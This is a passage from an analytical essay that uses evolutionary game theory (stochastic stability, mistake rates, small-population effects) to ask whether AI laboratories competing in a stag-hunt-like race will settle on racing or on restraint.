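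At an initial error rate of 5 per cent, this barrier disappears. When 12 per cent are racing, about 13 per cent of those who revise choose to race, and racing also grows from every other starting share up to one half. A steady supply of ordinary mistakes and the replies to them is enough to spread racing, without any coincidence. For example, if laboratories revise once a quarter, half of a large population that began with restraint would be racing after about 13 revisions each, or a little over three years.

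Kreindler and Young prove that such a tipping point exists in general. They call selection fast when the expected wait until a majority has switched stays below some limit, however large the population. If the initial error rate is above about 12 per cent, any degree of risk dominance is enough for fast selection. At lower error rates, the risk-dominant action needs a larger advantage. In the running example, the tipping point is an initial error rate of about 4.3 per cent. For an error rate of about 5 per cent, Kreindler and Young put typical waits at 20 to 50 periods, similar to those in Ellison's local model.

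They also give an interpretation in which nobody makes mistakes. If players differ permanently in how much they gain from each action, a large population behaves much as if its members sometimes made mistakes. A few laboratories that value being first more than the others do could then start the shift to racing.

Part of this fits the AI race well. The laboratories all watch one another, and it is reasonable to assume that they make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. But the result depends on a large population, where an error rate of 5 per cent produces a predictable number of racers each period. Among five laboratories with that error rate, nobody errs in 77 per cent of periods. The proof that waits stay short as the population grows without limit is therefore of little use for a fixed group of five, and we need to calculate the waits for such a group directly.

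When racing is risk dominant, fast selection can take a population from restraint to racing, but no similar process takes a large population from racing to restraint. This asymmetry is part of Ellison and colleagues' criterion for fast convergence, which requires players to reach the new behaviour quickly and be slow to leave it.

### The waits for five actors

The rule given earlier for larger groups, that slightly more than qN mistakes break all-race, assumes that actors count their own current choice as part of the population they respond to. This makes almost no difference among 100 players, but it matters among five. The calculation here uses a rule from Weidenholzer's survey in which players respond only to the others' choices.

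Suppose all five restrain and one races by mistake. Each of the remaining four sees three of its four rivals restraining. This share, 3/4, is above the 2/3 threshold, so they continue to restrain and the lone racer returns to restraint. If two race by mistake, each of the other three sees only two of its four rivals restraining, and racing becomes its best reply.

Now suppose all five race. If two restrain by mistake, each of the other three sees only two of its four rivals restraining and keeps racing. If three restrain by mistake, each of the other two sees three of its four rivals restraining and would rather restrain too. So two simultaneous mistakes can upset all-restrain, and three can upset all-race.

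At a mistake rate of 0.1, the probability that at least two of the five err in the same period is

10(0.1)²(0.9)³ + 10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ = 0.08146.

The four terms are the probabilities of exactly two, three, four and five mistakes. Dropping the first term gives the probability of at least three mistakes, 0.00856. If every such coincidence counts as a switch, the expected waits are 1/0.08146, or about 12 periods, to leave all-restrain and 1/0.00856, or about 117 periods, to leave all-race. The table shows the same calculation for a mistake rate of 0.01.

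| Mistake rate | Shortest wait to leave all-restrain | Shortest wait to leave all-race | Long-run share of time at all-race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 periods (3 years) | 117 periods (29 years) | 90% |
| 0.01 | 1,020 periods (255 years) | 101,500 periods (25,000 years) | 99% |

These are the shortest waits, because enough mistakes can occur together without causing a switch. Two mistakes at all-restrain and three at all-race both lead to two racers and three restrainers, and in that state every actor would prefer to change. If they reconsider one at a time in random order, the first to move is a restrainer three times out of five, so racing wins slightly more often than restraint. At a mistake rate of 0.1, the wait then becomes about 19 periods to leave all-restrain and 270 to leave all-race, ignoring further mistakes while play settles. If all five reconsider at once, they all change,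 which leaves three racers, and racing takes over. Three mistakes are then not enough to leave all-race, and the wait for the four needed is about 2,200 periods.

The table also shows that a sharper prediction comes with a longer wait. At a mistake rate of 0.1, all-race accounts for about 90 per cent of the long-run time, which still leaves a noticeable share for restraint. Reducing the mistake rate to 0.01 raises all-race's share to 99 per cent, but makes the wait to leave all-race almost 900 times as long.

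Adding actors has a similar effect. At a mistake rate of 0.1, ten laboratories would race for a larger share of the time than five, but they would take about 110,000 periods to leave all-race, while five would take 117. A small group can change within a human lifetime, but only because the difference between the two conventions is smaller.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories going through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. The laboratories compete for a commercial prize that favours early arrival, but a catastrophe at any one of them would destroy what they all stand to gain.

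In Gan's main scenario, three racing laboratories cross the takeoff period in 18 months. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for all three to maximise their joint payoff, they take 69 months. Gan takes the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusts his model so that racing laboratories match it, so neither figure is a forecast. He also tests takeoff periods from 9 to 36 months.

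With four periods a year, 18 months is 6 periods and 69 months is about 23. The table gives the chance that five actors leave their starting convention within each of these times. It uses a mistake rate of 0.1 and again counts every coincidence as a switch.

| | Within 6 quarters | Within 23 quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving all-restrain | 40% | 86% |
| Leaving all-race | 5% | 18% |

Actors that begin by racing will therefore most likely still be racing at the end, even if the period lasts 69 months. They race because they started that way and too few mistakes happened at the same time to change it. The long-run theorem would also predict racing, but it does not explain why they race here.

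Restraint is much less secure, and a 40 per cent chance of losing it within 18 months would be alarming. This gives some support to the worry behind the theorem, since the same payoffs that make racing prevail in the long run also make restraint easier to upset in the short run. But the figure depends heavily on the mistake rate. A rate of 0.1 means each actor departs from its usual policy about once every two and a half years. At a rate of 0.01, the chance of leaving all-restrain is about 0.6 per cent in 6 quarters and 2 per cent in 23. Nobody has measured the mistake rate of AI developers. These calculations also assume mistakes are independent, and a shock that hit several laboratories at once could make either switch much more likely.

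The competition could also last longer than Gan's takeoff period, since laboratories may race for years before takeoff starts. With a mistake rate of 0.1, five actors that began by racing would have a 29 per cent chance of leaving all-race within ten years, or 40 periods. One full cycle, from restraint to racing and back, would take about 129 periods on average, or 32 years. It would take many such cycles, and so several centuries of the same game, for the shares of time spent in racing and restraint to come close to 90 and 10 per cent.

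Changing course more than four times a year would shorten the waits only if AI developers also made mistakes more often per year. Suppose they revise every month but each departs from its usual policy as often per year as before, so that the monthly mistake rate is 1/30. The wait to leave all-restrain rises from about 3 years to 8, and the wait to leave all-race from about 29 years to roughly 240. The waits grow because developers that reconsider more often also correct their mistakes sooner, so two or three mistakes are less likely to overlap.

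Unlike all of these calculations, Gan's model has each laboratory choose a single research share and keep it for the whole takeoff period. If real developers were that committed, there would be no later periods in which mistakes could accumulate, and the first choice would determine the outcome.

The danger in his main scenario is also concentrated near the end. The racing laboratories face a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, and three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last 3 of the 18 months, which is a single period in the worked examples. A group that restrained for five periods and raced in the sixth would have spent most of its time at the safer convention but still raced through the most dangerous part.

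## What changes with two to six actors

Five laboratories that are all racing could leave that convention within decades, while ten would need millennia. The long-run theorems therefore seem more applicable to a real AI race when there are few players. But having fewer players can also change which convention prevails. With only two, that depends as much on how they learn as on their payoffs.

### A condition that depends on the number of players

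The long-run result matches risk dominance exactly only in a large population. For N players, the rule that Kandori, Mailath and Rob used selects all-restrain only if

a(1 − 2/N) − c > d(1 − 2/N) − b.

As N grows, 2/N shrinks towards zero and leaves a − c > d − b, the usual test of whether restraint is risk dominant. Antal, Nowak and Traulsen (2008), in *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates*, traced the extra term to the fact that nobody plays against themselves. Suppose half of the N players restrain. A restrainer then meets N/2 − 1 other restrainers and N/2 racers, while a racer meets N/2 restrainers and N/2 − 1 other racers. Each player meets one fewer of their own kind than of the other, so a and d, the payoffs from meeting one's own kind, count for less than b and c.

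If players also earned a payoff from meeting themselves, the correction would vanish and risk dominance would determine which equilibrium is selected for any N. The earlier counts for ten laboratories (four mistakes to upset all-restrain and seven to upset all-race) included this payoff for simplicity. Without it, Kandori, Mailath and Rob's rule gives three and eight, which favours racing even more.

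With two players, 2/N equals 1, so a and d drop out and the condition becomes b > c. All-restrain prevails only if a lone restrainer does better than a lone racer. In anything that resembles a race, the lone racer does better, so the rule selects all-race no matter how much both players would gain from mutual restraint.

If the payoff for mutual restraint in the running example rises from 4 to 10, a laboratory that abandons mutual restraint alone loses 7, while one that abandons mutual racing alone still loses 2. The restraint threshold falls from 2/3 to 2/9, which makes restraint risk dominant as well as payoff dominant.

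Suppose two laboratories play this second game and both restrain until one races by mistake. The racer earns 3 and the restrainer earns 0. Under Kandori, Mailath and Rob's rule, players switch to whichever action is earning more, so the restrainer starts to race too. If both are racing and one restrains by mistake, the racer again earns 3 and the restrainer 0, so the restrainer goes back to racing. One mistake is therefore enough to move the laboratories from all-restrain to all-race, but moving them back takes two mistakes at once, so all-race prevails in the long run.

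With four laboratories, the answer reverses. When two restrain and two race, each restrainer meets one restrainer and two racers and earns 10/3 on average, while each racer meets two restrainers and one racer and earns 8/3. Restraint therefore spreads, so two mistakes are enough to upset all-race, but it takes three to upset all-restrain. With three laboratories, it takes two mistakes to upset either convention, so counting mistakes doesn't favor either one.

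Adding players only gradually weakens the bias towards racing. If the other three payoffs stay the same, the condition holds when mutual restraint is worth more than 8 among four players, more than 6.5 among six, and more than 5 in a very large population.

Antal and colleagues found that the condition does not require mistakes to be rare. In their model, each player looks at one other player at random and copies that player's action with a probability that rises with the difference in earnings. These imitators sometimes copy someone who is doing worse, so a single mistake can spread by luck. The inequality still determines which action is more common over the long run, whatever the mistake rate and however strongly earnings influence copying. (It does need payoffs that add up across separate encounters, and copying that depends only on differences in earnings.)

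### Three rules and three answers

The two-player result arises because the rule compares what the two laboratories earn now and leaves out the effect of a laboratory's own switch. When one laboratory races and the other restrains in the second game, racing earns 3 and restraint earns 0, so the racer keeps racing. But if it switched to restraint, both laboratories would be restraining and it would earn 10. Leaving out this effect matters little in a population of 100, where one player's switch hardly changes anything, but with two players it changes half of the population.

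Sandholm, in *Simple and Clever Decision Rules in Single Population Evolutionary Models*, calls players simple if they compare their own payoff with that of an opponent using the other action, and clever if they compare what each action would earn them if their opponents' actions stayed the same. Only clever players make a best reply in the usual sense. Weidenholzer explains that Kandori, Mailath and Rob's players are really imitators who copy the action with the higher average earnings.

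Sandholm (1998), in *Simple and Clever Decision Rules for a Model of Evolution*, showed that imitation in a small group can lead players to coordinate on an action that is worse for them whatever the others do. For example, suppose two laboratories each get 4 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 2. Each laboratory does better by showing restraint, whatever the other does. But if one races by mistake, the other copies it because it got more, and both end up with 1.

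The long-run result is different in a two-player game with true best replies. In any stag hunt, each laboratory's best reply is to copy what the other is doing. If one makes a mistake, each would prefer to match the other, and the outcome depends on which reconsiders first. A single mistake can therefore upset either convention, and over an unlimited run the two conventions take up equal shares of the time. The payoffs do not affect these shares, even if mutual restraint is worth far more than the alternative.

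Weidenholzer adopts the best-reply rule and remarks that it gives qualitatively the same results. That is fair for large populations, but it fails for two players and can also fail for four. If the restraint threshold is between 1/3 and 2/3, four players need two mistakes to upset either convention, so the best-reply rule selects neither. In the second game, where the threshold is 2/9, one mistake upsets all-race among four players, while upsetting all-restrain takes three.

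Risk dominance returns if costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. Under the logit rule, a player who reconsiders makes a mistake costing L with probability

1 / (1 + e^(βL)),

where β again measures how closely players follow their payoffs. Suppose β is 1. In the second game, a laboratory that reconsiders during mutual restraint races by mistake about once in 1,100 times, because the mistake costs 7. During mutual racing, a mistake costs only 2, and it happens about once in 8 times. One mistake is still enough to upset either convention, but the mistake that upsets restraint is much less common.

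If the two laboratories reconsider one at a time, the time they spend at all-restrain divided by the time they spend at all-race is exactly

e^(β[(a − c) − (d − b)]).

The exponent compares the two losses that define risk dominance. In the second game with β = 1, the ratio is e⁵, or about 148, and the laboratories spend 99 per cent of their time in mutual restraint. In the running example, they spend 61 per cent of their time in mutual racing, 22 per cent in mutual restraint and the rest choosing different actions from each other. As β rises, the share of time spent in the risk-dominant convention approaches 100 per cent in both games.

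The long-run outcomes for two players are therefore:

| Rule | Running example | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the action that earns more | All-race | All-race |
| Best reply, all mistakes equally likely | Neither | Neither |
| Logit | All-race | All-restrain |

The first rule is hard to defend for two well-informed laboratories. A laboratory that simply copies the leader behaves as if it cared only about being ahead. Some developers may care only about that, but then the payoffs should reflect that preference. If each laboratory wanted only to earn more than the other, racing would be better whatever its rival did, and the game would no longer be a stag hunt.

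The other two rules differ only in how mistakes happen. Applying the long-run theory to a race between two companies, or between the United States and China, requires evidence about the kinds of mistakes the actors make as well as their payoffs.

### When one racer spoils restraint for everyone

The analysis so far has treated each laboratory's payoff as an average over its rivals, so restraint by most of them is worth nearly as much as restraint by all. This may be too optimistic. A single racer may destroy the benefits of restraint if one reckless release could cause a disaster for everyone, or if the first to finish takes the whole prize.

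Suppose a laboratory that shows restraint gets a payoff of 4 if all its rivals do the same and 0 otherwise. A laboratory that races gets 3 if all its rivals show restraint and 2 if at least one of them races. A laboratory then prefers restraint only when all its rivals show restraint.

When all laboratories are restraining, one mistaken switch to racing is enough to make racing the best reply for all the others. When all are racing, a laboratory will choose restraint only after all N − 1 of its rivals have done so by mistake. With two laboratories, it takes one mistake to leave either state. With three or more, universal racing is harder to upset, so it prevails in the long run. Six laboratories, for example, would need five simultaneous mistakes to leave racing but only one to leave restraint. The sizes of the payoffs do not matter as long as each laboratory prefers restraint when all the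 others restrain.

This is the best case for applying the theorem to a few AI developers. It doesn't require a large population or estimates of the payoffs, and the result is the same for three actors as for six.

But it depends on treating all mistakes as equally likely. Under the logit rule, the payoffs matter again. If the laboratories reconsider one at a time, all-restrain prevails as β grows when

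a − c > (N − 1)(d − b).

The left side is what a laboratory loses by breaking universal restraint. The right side is the total loss of the N − 1 laboratories that would have to show restraint while others were still racing. With the payoffs of the second game, restraint prevails if 7 is larger than 2(N − 1), which is true for up to four laboratories but not for five or six. In the running example, racing prevails for any number of laboratories. So a single laboratory that races makes restraint fragile, especially in larger groups, but a large enough benefit from restraint can compensate.

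The game also understates the benefit of partial restraint for some kinds of danger. If each racing laboratory adds its own risk of disaster, restraint by five of six would remove much of the danger, so the five's payoff from restraint should not be zero.

### People inside the laboratories, and earlier rivalries

A defender of the theorems might object to counting only laboratories and states, because there is a much larger population behind them. The theory was made for large populations, so if the AI race does involve one, the problems of very small groups might disappear.

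Treating the laboratories' staff and the officials who deal with them as a larger population does not add laboratories to the game. Many people contribute to each laboratory's decision, and any of them can depart from the usual policy. Suppose a board of five decides by majority vote, and each member errs independently with probability 0.1. The board makes the wrong decision only if at least three err, so the laboratory errs less than 1 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent if one member decided alone. The same number of laboratories must still err to move the game to another equilibrium, but the wait for that becomes much longer.

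The staff themselves would be the population only if each person chose between restraint and racing and earned a payoff that depended on what the others chose. Professional habits work roughly this way. Engineers repeatedly decide whether to run one more test before a deadline, see what their colleagues do, and take their habits with them when they change employers. A theorem about conventions could well apply to these habits, and we could use it to predict whether cutting corners is likely to become normal in the profession. But a board that decides whether to build a new system is playing a different game, with different payoffs and far fewer chances to revise its choice.

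Earlier rivalries are another candidate. Company and government leaders have seen arms races, patent races and price wars, and may have learned from them what rivals usually do. In Young's adaptive play, the players change from round to round but the game stays the same, so the actors in the AI race could be new players in a game that already has a convention.

If there were enough of those earlier rivalries, and most were stag hunts in which racing was risk dominant, the theorem would give some reason to expect today's actors to start with a habit of racing. This seems to be the most plausible way for a long-run result to apply to a one-time race. The long wait would also no longer be a problem, because it would already have happened.

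However, the convention would then reflect the payoffs of the old rivalries, which may differ from those of the AI race. Suppose leaders have learned from the past to expect restraint from a rival only one time in ten. In the second game, restraint would earn them 1 on average and racing 2.1, so they would race, although restraint is risk dominant in that game. If they had learned to expect restraint three times in ten, restraint would earn 3 and racing 2.3, so they would show restraint. In either case, the theorem would help to explain the beliefs with which the actors enter the AI race, but it would not apply to the race itself.

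It is also unclear which earlier rivalries count as precedents. A leader who thinks of the nuclear arms race may have different expectations from one who thinks of the treaties that later limited it. Adaptive play avoids this problem by assuming that every recorded round was the same game.

### Populations of imitating developers

A third way to get a large population is to include one in the model from the start. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) does this for a race to dominate some field of AI. Two developers race over a number of rounds, and each can develop safely or unsafely. Safe development costs 1 per round, while unsafe development costs nothing and is s times as fast. The developers share a benefit of 4 in each round, and the first to finish wins a prize of 10,000. An unsafe developer may be caught in any round and lose that round's benefit. With probability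 p, it also suffers a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned.

The developers belong to a population of 100. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some start safe and then copy what their opponent did in the previous round. A developer copies another's strategy with a probability that rises with how much more the other earns on average, as in Antal and colleagues' model. New strategies appear so rarely that each one either takes over the population or dies out before the next arrives. Han and colleagues calculate the stationary distribution over the strategies.

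When the prize is close enough to outweigh the benefits from each round, the outcome depends on the relative speed of unsafe developers, s, and the risk, p. Safe development prevails if p is above 1 − 1/(3s), and it is better for the whole population if p is above 1 − 1/s. If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 0.78 and 0.33. Han and colleagues call the range between the thresholds the dilemma zone, where everyone would do better if all were safe but the population ends up unsafe. They conclude that regulation helps in such a race only in this zone.

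When the prize is far away, safe developers usually prevail. Han and colleagues even find a reverse dilemma there, in which average earnings would be higher if developers took more risks. (These are the earnings of the developers, and in the main version of the model a disaster hurts only the developer that causes it.)

Much of the dilemma zone has nothing to do with equilibrium selection, although this result looks like an example of the long-run theorem in an AI race. If we count earnings per round, as the model does, and ignore everything except the prize, a developer gets half a share when both are safe and 1.5(1 − p) shares when it alone is unsafe. When p is below 2/3, a developer earns more by being unsafe, whether its opponent is safe or unsafe. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and any theory would predict unsafe development. Han and colleagues' example with a risk of 0.6 is of this kind.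 Their population faces a stag hunt and settles on the worse equilibrium only when p is between 0.67 and 0.78.

The upper threshold of 0.78 also depends on the population size of 100. If the same imitators were either always safe or always unsafe, Antal and colleagues' condition would give a threshold of about 0.83 for a population of six and 0.87 for a population of four. With two developers, no risk short of certain disaster would make safety prevail. The 0.78 threshold therefore applies to large populations whose members meet in pairs, not to two laboratories.

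Han and colleagues also let more than two developers compete in each race, still drawing them from the population of 100. With five in each race, the upper threshold rises from 0.78 to 0.94, because a single unsafe developer can beat the other four to the prize. This resembles the game in which one racer can undo the restraint of all the others, and it again suggests that safety is harder to sustain in a larger race.

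Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran a related race with language models as the players. In races with three to five players, the effect of adding competitors differed from model to model. Some of the models also had trouble keeping track of the race, so this is weak evidence about how companies behave. Pham and colleagues warn that their repeated runs are not samples from an evolutionary population. Running a game many times doesn't produce the learning from one race to the next that long-run results depend on.

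A newer version of Han's model has the same structure. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, add a fourth strategy, which starts unsafe and then copies the opponent. New strategies appear more often, at a rate of 0.02 or 0.05, so several can be present at once. When earnings strongly influence which strategies are copied, the most common strategy is to be always unsafe if the maximum risk of a setback is 10 per cent, to start unsafe and then copy the opponent if it is 60 per cent, and to start safe and then copy the opponent if it is 90 per cent.

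Fernández Domingos and Han fitted this model to the choices of people who played the race in pairs. The best fit has a β of 0.01, so a developer who is 50 points ahead, in a game with a prize of 100, is copied just 62 per cent of the time. They also report that the strategies favoured at each level of risk match the equilibria of the game, and that at the highest risk the game has only one equilibrium. There, as in much of Han's earlier dilemma zone, the model can predict what people do without any need to select between a good and a bad convention.

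In all these models, a population of developers plays many races. Each race may last only a few rounds, but developers see who earned more and carry the successful strategies into the next one. This reasonably describes competition in narrower markets, such as medical software or customer service, where many firms compete repeatedly and those that fail are soon replaced. It is a much poorer fit for a race to build the first system that can outperform people at nearly everything, because there aren't a hundred developers with completed races to compare, and the winner of the first race may leave nobody able to hold a second.

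Han and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They model a distant goal such as human-level AI as reachable in one race, and suggest that later models divide it into several. That would bring back some repetition, but the winner of one stage would enter the next with more money, more computing power and better systems than its rivals, so the developers would not be repeating the same game.

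## Which mistakes the actors make

The fourth premise is that mistakes are rare, independent and equally likely everywhere. For two laboratories, the outcome can depend on this premise alone, as the logit rule showed.

### Mistake rates that differ between conventions

Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, let the mistake rate depend on what the population is doing. In their example, the better convention gives each player a payoff of 8 and the risk-dominant one gives 6. A player who is the only one to leave the better convention loses 4, and a player who is the only one to leave the risk-dominant convention loses 6. The better convention's action is therefore the best reply only if more than 3/5 of the others use it.

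Weidenholzer illustrates their argument with 101 players and the same threshold. It takes 40 mistakes to leave the better convention and 60 to leave the risk-dominant one. Now suppose players err with probability ε in the risk-dominant convention but only ε² in the better one. Forty mistakes in the better convention then have a probability of roughly (ε²)⁴⁰, or ε⁸⁰, which makes them as unlikely as 80 ordinary mistakes. The comparison is now 80 against 60, and the better convention prevails. (Weidenholzer describes this as making mistakes "twice as often" in the risk-dominant convention, but the gap is much larger. If ε is 1 in 100, they are a hundred times as common there.)

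Bergin and Lipman show that, in a large population, raising ε to any power above 3/2 for the rate in the better convention is enough for the reversal, so squaring it is more than necessary. They also prove that for any long-run pattern that is possible without mistakes, including any split of time between two conventions, some choice of very small mistake rates produces a long-run outcome arbitrarily close to that pattern. Which equilibrium is selected therefore depends on an assumption about how the mistake rate varies, not just on mistakes being rare.

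However, a fixed ratio between the rates does not change the outcome in the limit. If mistakes are always three times as common in one convention as in the other, the counts of 40 and 60 still determine the outcome once mistakes are rare enough. One could therefore defend the original theorems by arguing that real mistake rates probably differ by some moderate factor.

This defence is weak for five actors over any realistic time. The table repeats the earlier calculation for the running example, where two simultaneous mistakes upset all-restrain and three upset all-race, but uses a separate mistake rate for each convention. It again counts every such set of simultaneous mistakes as a switch.

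| Mistake rate while all restrain | Mistake rate while all race | Wait to leave all-restrain | Wait to leave all-race | Long-run share of time at all-race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 12 periods | 117 periods | 90% |
| 3% | 10% | 118 periods | 117 periods | 50% |
| 1% | 10% | 1,020 periods | 117 periods | 10% |
| 0.3% | 1% | 11,200 periods | 101,500 periods | 90% |

If laboratories are slightly more than three times as likely to depart from racing by mistake as from restraint, the advantage of racing disappears. The last row has the same ratio of mistake rates as the second, but all mistakes are ten times rarer. Racing regains its 90 per cent share, as the theory requires, but leaving it now takes about 25,000 years.

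Bergin and Lipman give several reasons to expect unequal mistake rates. If mistakes are experiments, players who already earn the highest payoff in the game have little reason to experiment, while players stuck in the worse convention may try the other action in the hope of reaching the better one. If mistakes are calculation errors, they should be more common in complicated situations. Mistake rates may also depend on experience, as in work by Blume that they cite, where players err less in a state the more often they have visited it. The long-run outcome is no longer unique there either.

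### Losses or dissatisfaction

The best-known reply is van Damme and Weibull's *Evolution and refinement with endogenous mistake probabilities* (2000). They accept that mistake rates vary but object that Bergin and Lipman did not explain how. In van Damme and Weibull's model, players can make slips less likely by taking more care. Care takes effort, and avoiding slips completely would take infinite effort, so a sensible player takes more care when a slip would reduce their payoff more.

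With one of the cost functions they use, the chance of a slip is

δ / (δ + L),

where L is the expected loss from a slip and δ measures how costly care is. Suppose a laboratory that slips picks one of its two actions at random. In the running example, racing by mistake during mutual restraint costs 1 and restraining by mistake during mutual racing costs 2, so the expected losses from a slip are 0.5 and 1. If δ is 0.1, a laboratory slips in 1/6 of periods during mutual restraint and 1/11 during mutual racing. Half of these slips happen to pick the usual action anyway, which leaves mistake rates of about 8.3 and 4.5 per cent.

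Leaving all-race already takes more mistakes than leaving all-restrain, and here those mistakes are also rarer. For five actors, the wait to leave all-restrain is about 17 periods and the wait to leave all-race is about 1,140, so in the long run the actors all race more than 98 per cent of the time. As with the logit rule, the result requires only that mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer, and it holds in every symmetric stag hunt.

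Asymmetric games need further conditions. Van Damme and Weibull give an example in which the two players receive 5 and 1 under one convention, 2 each under the other, and nothing if they fail to coordinate. The first convention is risk dominant, since 5 × 1 is larger than 2 × 2. But the player who receives 1 under it loses only 1 by deviating. If mistakes that lose a player 1 are vastly more common than mistakes that lose 2, that player's mistakes can make the other convention prevail. A race between a leading laboratory and one far behind could have this form, so the reply is less secure there than between equals.

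*Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005) argues that van Damme and Weibull's result comes from players considering losses when they decide how careful to be, not from the cost of care. This seems to be the main point of disagreement with Bergin and Lipman, and the two views have opposite implications in the running example. A laboratory in mutual restraint loses only 1 by racing, so if losses determine mistakes, it departs more often than a racing laboratory does. But it also earns 4 rather than 2, so if dissatisfaction determines mistakes, it departs less often.

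If losses determine mistakes, there is also less reason to think mistakes are rare. Ille, in *State-Dependent Stochastic Stability and the Non-Existence of Conventions*, points out that people who lose almost nothing by departing from their best reply can be expected to do so often. He finds that a population may then hover around a mixture of the two actions, or stay at the convention it started from if that convention is robust enough. Neither outcome fits the usual picture, in which a population moves between conventions and spends most of its time at one.

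The small losses also make restraint fragile in a group of five. If all five laboratories are restraining and one starts to race, each of the other four still has three restraining rivals but gains only 0.25 from continuing to restrain. Under the slip formula above, its chance of racing by mistake rises from 8 to 22 per cent. If all five are racing and one starts to restrain, each of the others still gains 1.25 from racing, and its chance of restraining by mistake is only 7 per cent.

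Experiments give some support to a third account, in which people depart from their best reply on purpose. According to Newton (2018), in *Building Stable Conventions*, studies of coordination games by Mäs and Nax, by Lim and Neary, and by Hwang and colleagues support a model in which people play best replies but sometimes deviate in a partly intentional way. Other experiments, Newton adds, find a mixture of best replies and imitation. These findings are evidence against treating all departures as blind errors, but they don't show how often an AI laboratory or a government would depart from its best reply.

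In a stag hunt, deliberate departures from a convention probably favour restraint. All the laboratories prefer mutual restraint, so one might stop racing in the hope that others will follow, but none would break mutual restraint to bring about mutual racing. If accidents caused departures in 3 per cent of periods under both conventions, and attempts to lead the others to restraint raised the rate to 10 per cent while everyone raced, five actors would spend about half their time at each convention, as in the second row of the table.

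Newton also proves that the long-run prediction can hold even if the actors make different kinds of mistakes. Suppose that each player's rule leans towards racing, meaning that however likely the player is to switch to restraint given the others' choices, it is not much less likely to switch to racing if those choices are reversed, or if they are reversed and still more of the others race. All-race is then stochastically stable, even if some players give best replies, others imitate, and some occasionally act as a coalition. But if some actors deliberately try to lead the others to restraint, their rules may not lean towards racing.

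### Noisy learning

In the original theorems, mistakes interrupt an otherwise reliable process of learning. If the learning itself is unreliable, a different convention may prevail.

In *Efficient equilibrium selection in evolutionary games with random matching* (Robson and Vega-Redondo, 1996), players meet at random and then adopt the action that earned more on average in those meetings. As mistakes become rare, the payoff-dominant convention prevails even if the other one is risk dominant.

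Chance meetings explain the difference. Suppose a large population with the payoffs of the running example is racing, and two laboratories restrain by mistake. If they happen to meet each other, both earn 4 while every racer earns 2, and the others start to copy them. Two mistakes are therefore enough to move the population from racing to restraint, however large it is. In a population that restrains, a laboratory that races by mistake earns at most 3, while restrainers who meet each other earn 4. Racing earns more on average only if restrainers meet racers often enough, which requires more than a fifth of the population to race by mistake.

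This result is encouraging for restraint, but AI developers do not interact in separate pairs. Two laboratories that agree to hold back must still compete with all the others. The result would be relevant if two of them could make a pact whose benefits the rest could not take away, and if the rest could see that the pact had left the two better off.

In *Muddling Through*, Binmore and Samuelson (1994) study players who occasionally compare their recent payoff, which depends partly on luck, with a fixed aspiration level. A player whose payoff falls short gives up its action and copies a randomly chosen member of the population. The only mistake in the model is a small chance that the player adopts the opposite action instead.

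One such mistake is enough to start a change of convention. If five laboratories are racing and one restrains by mistake, a second may have a disappointing year and copy it, and a third may then do the same. If mistakes become ten times rarer, the wait for the convention to change therefore becomes only about ten times longer. Without this kind of learning, three laboratories would have to make the mistake at once, and the wait would become roughly a thousand times longer.

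Binmore and Samuelson find that their players sometimes settle on the payoff-dominant equilibrium and sometimes on the risk-dominant one. Both outcomes can be seen with five laboratories that have the payoffs of the running example. Suppose the laboratories reconsider one at a time, and each unit of lost payoff adds ten percentage points to the chance that a laboratory gives up its current action. If that chance is 20 per cent under mutual restraint and 40 per cent under mutual racing, the laboratories race 58 per cent of the time in the long run as mistakes become rare. If the chance is 1 per cent under mutual restraint and 21 per cent under mutual racing, they show restraint 76 per cent of the time. The difference in payoffs is the same in both cases, but in the second the laboratories rarely give up mutual restraint.

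Copying a rival at random is a crude description of how a laboratory sets its strategy. It is more believable that a laboratory gives up a strategy after disappointing results, in which case the outcome depends on what results each laboratory considers good enough.

Binmore and Samuelson also distinguish four time scales. In the short run, players stay close to where they began. In the medium run, they start to respond to their payoffs. In the long run, they may reach an equilibrium, but the starting point still determines which one. The population's history stops mattering only in what they call the ultralong run, because by then shocks have repeatedly moved the population between equilibria. The "long-run equilibrium" of Kandori, Mailath and Rob belongs to the ultralong run, which noisy learning can make arrive sooner.

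### An action nobody would choose

A mistake need not consist of choosing the other reasonable action. Kim and Wong (2010), in *Long-run equilibria with dominated strategies*, proved that adding a single action that is worse than all the original ones, whatever the others do, can make any strict equilibrium the only long-run outcome. (An equilibrium is strict if a player who leaves it alone is worse off, as in both conventions here.)

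Adding sabotage to the running example shows how. A saboteur gets −21 from every encounter, so no laboratory would choose sabotage deliberately. A racer gets −14 from meeting a saboteur, and a restrainer gets −7. If five laboratories are racing and one commits sabotage by mistake, each of the others faces three racers and one saboteur. Racing then earns an average of (2 + 2 + 2 − 14)/4 = −2, while restraint earns (0 + 0 + 0 − 7)/4 = −1.75. Restraint is now the best reply, so one mistake can upset all-race. Upsetting all-restrain still takes two mistakes, so all-restrain now prevails in the long run.

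Sabotage would have the opposite effect if it hurt restrainers more than racers. The long-run prediction can therefore depend on whether the model includes an action that no actor wants to take.

For AI developers, a serious accident may be the closest equivalent. No laboratory would choose to cause one, but it could make racing much less attractive to the others for a while. A model that includes only restraint and racing leaves out such accidents, which may be the most likely way for a race to end.

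Weidenholzer (2012), in *Long-run equilibria, dominated strategies, and local interactions*, shows that the risk-dominant convention survives the addition of dominated strategies if players interact only with close neighbours. He also reports an argument by Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi that, in large populations, local interaction lets the convention survive unequal mistake rates. Both arguments rely on the risk-dominant action spreading from neighbour to neighbour, as on Ellison's circle, so they hardly apply to AI developers.

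### Deliberate departures and shared shocks

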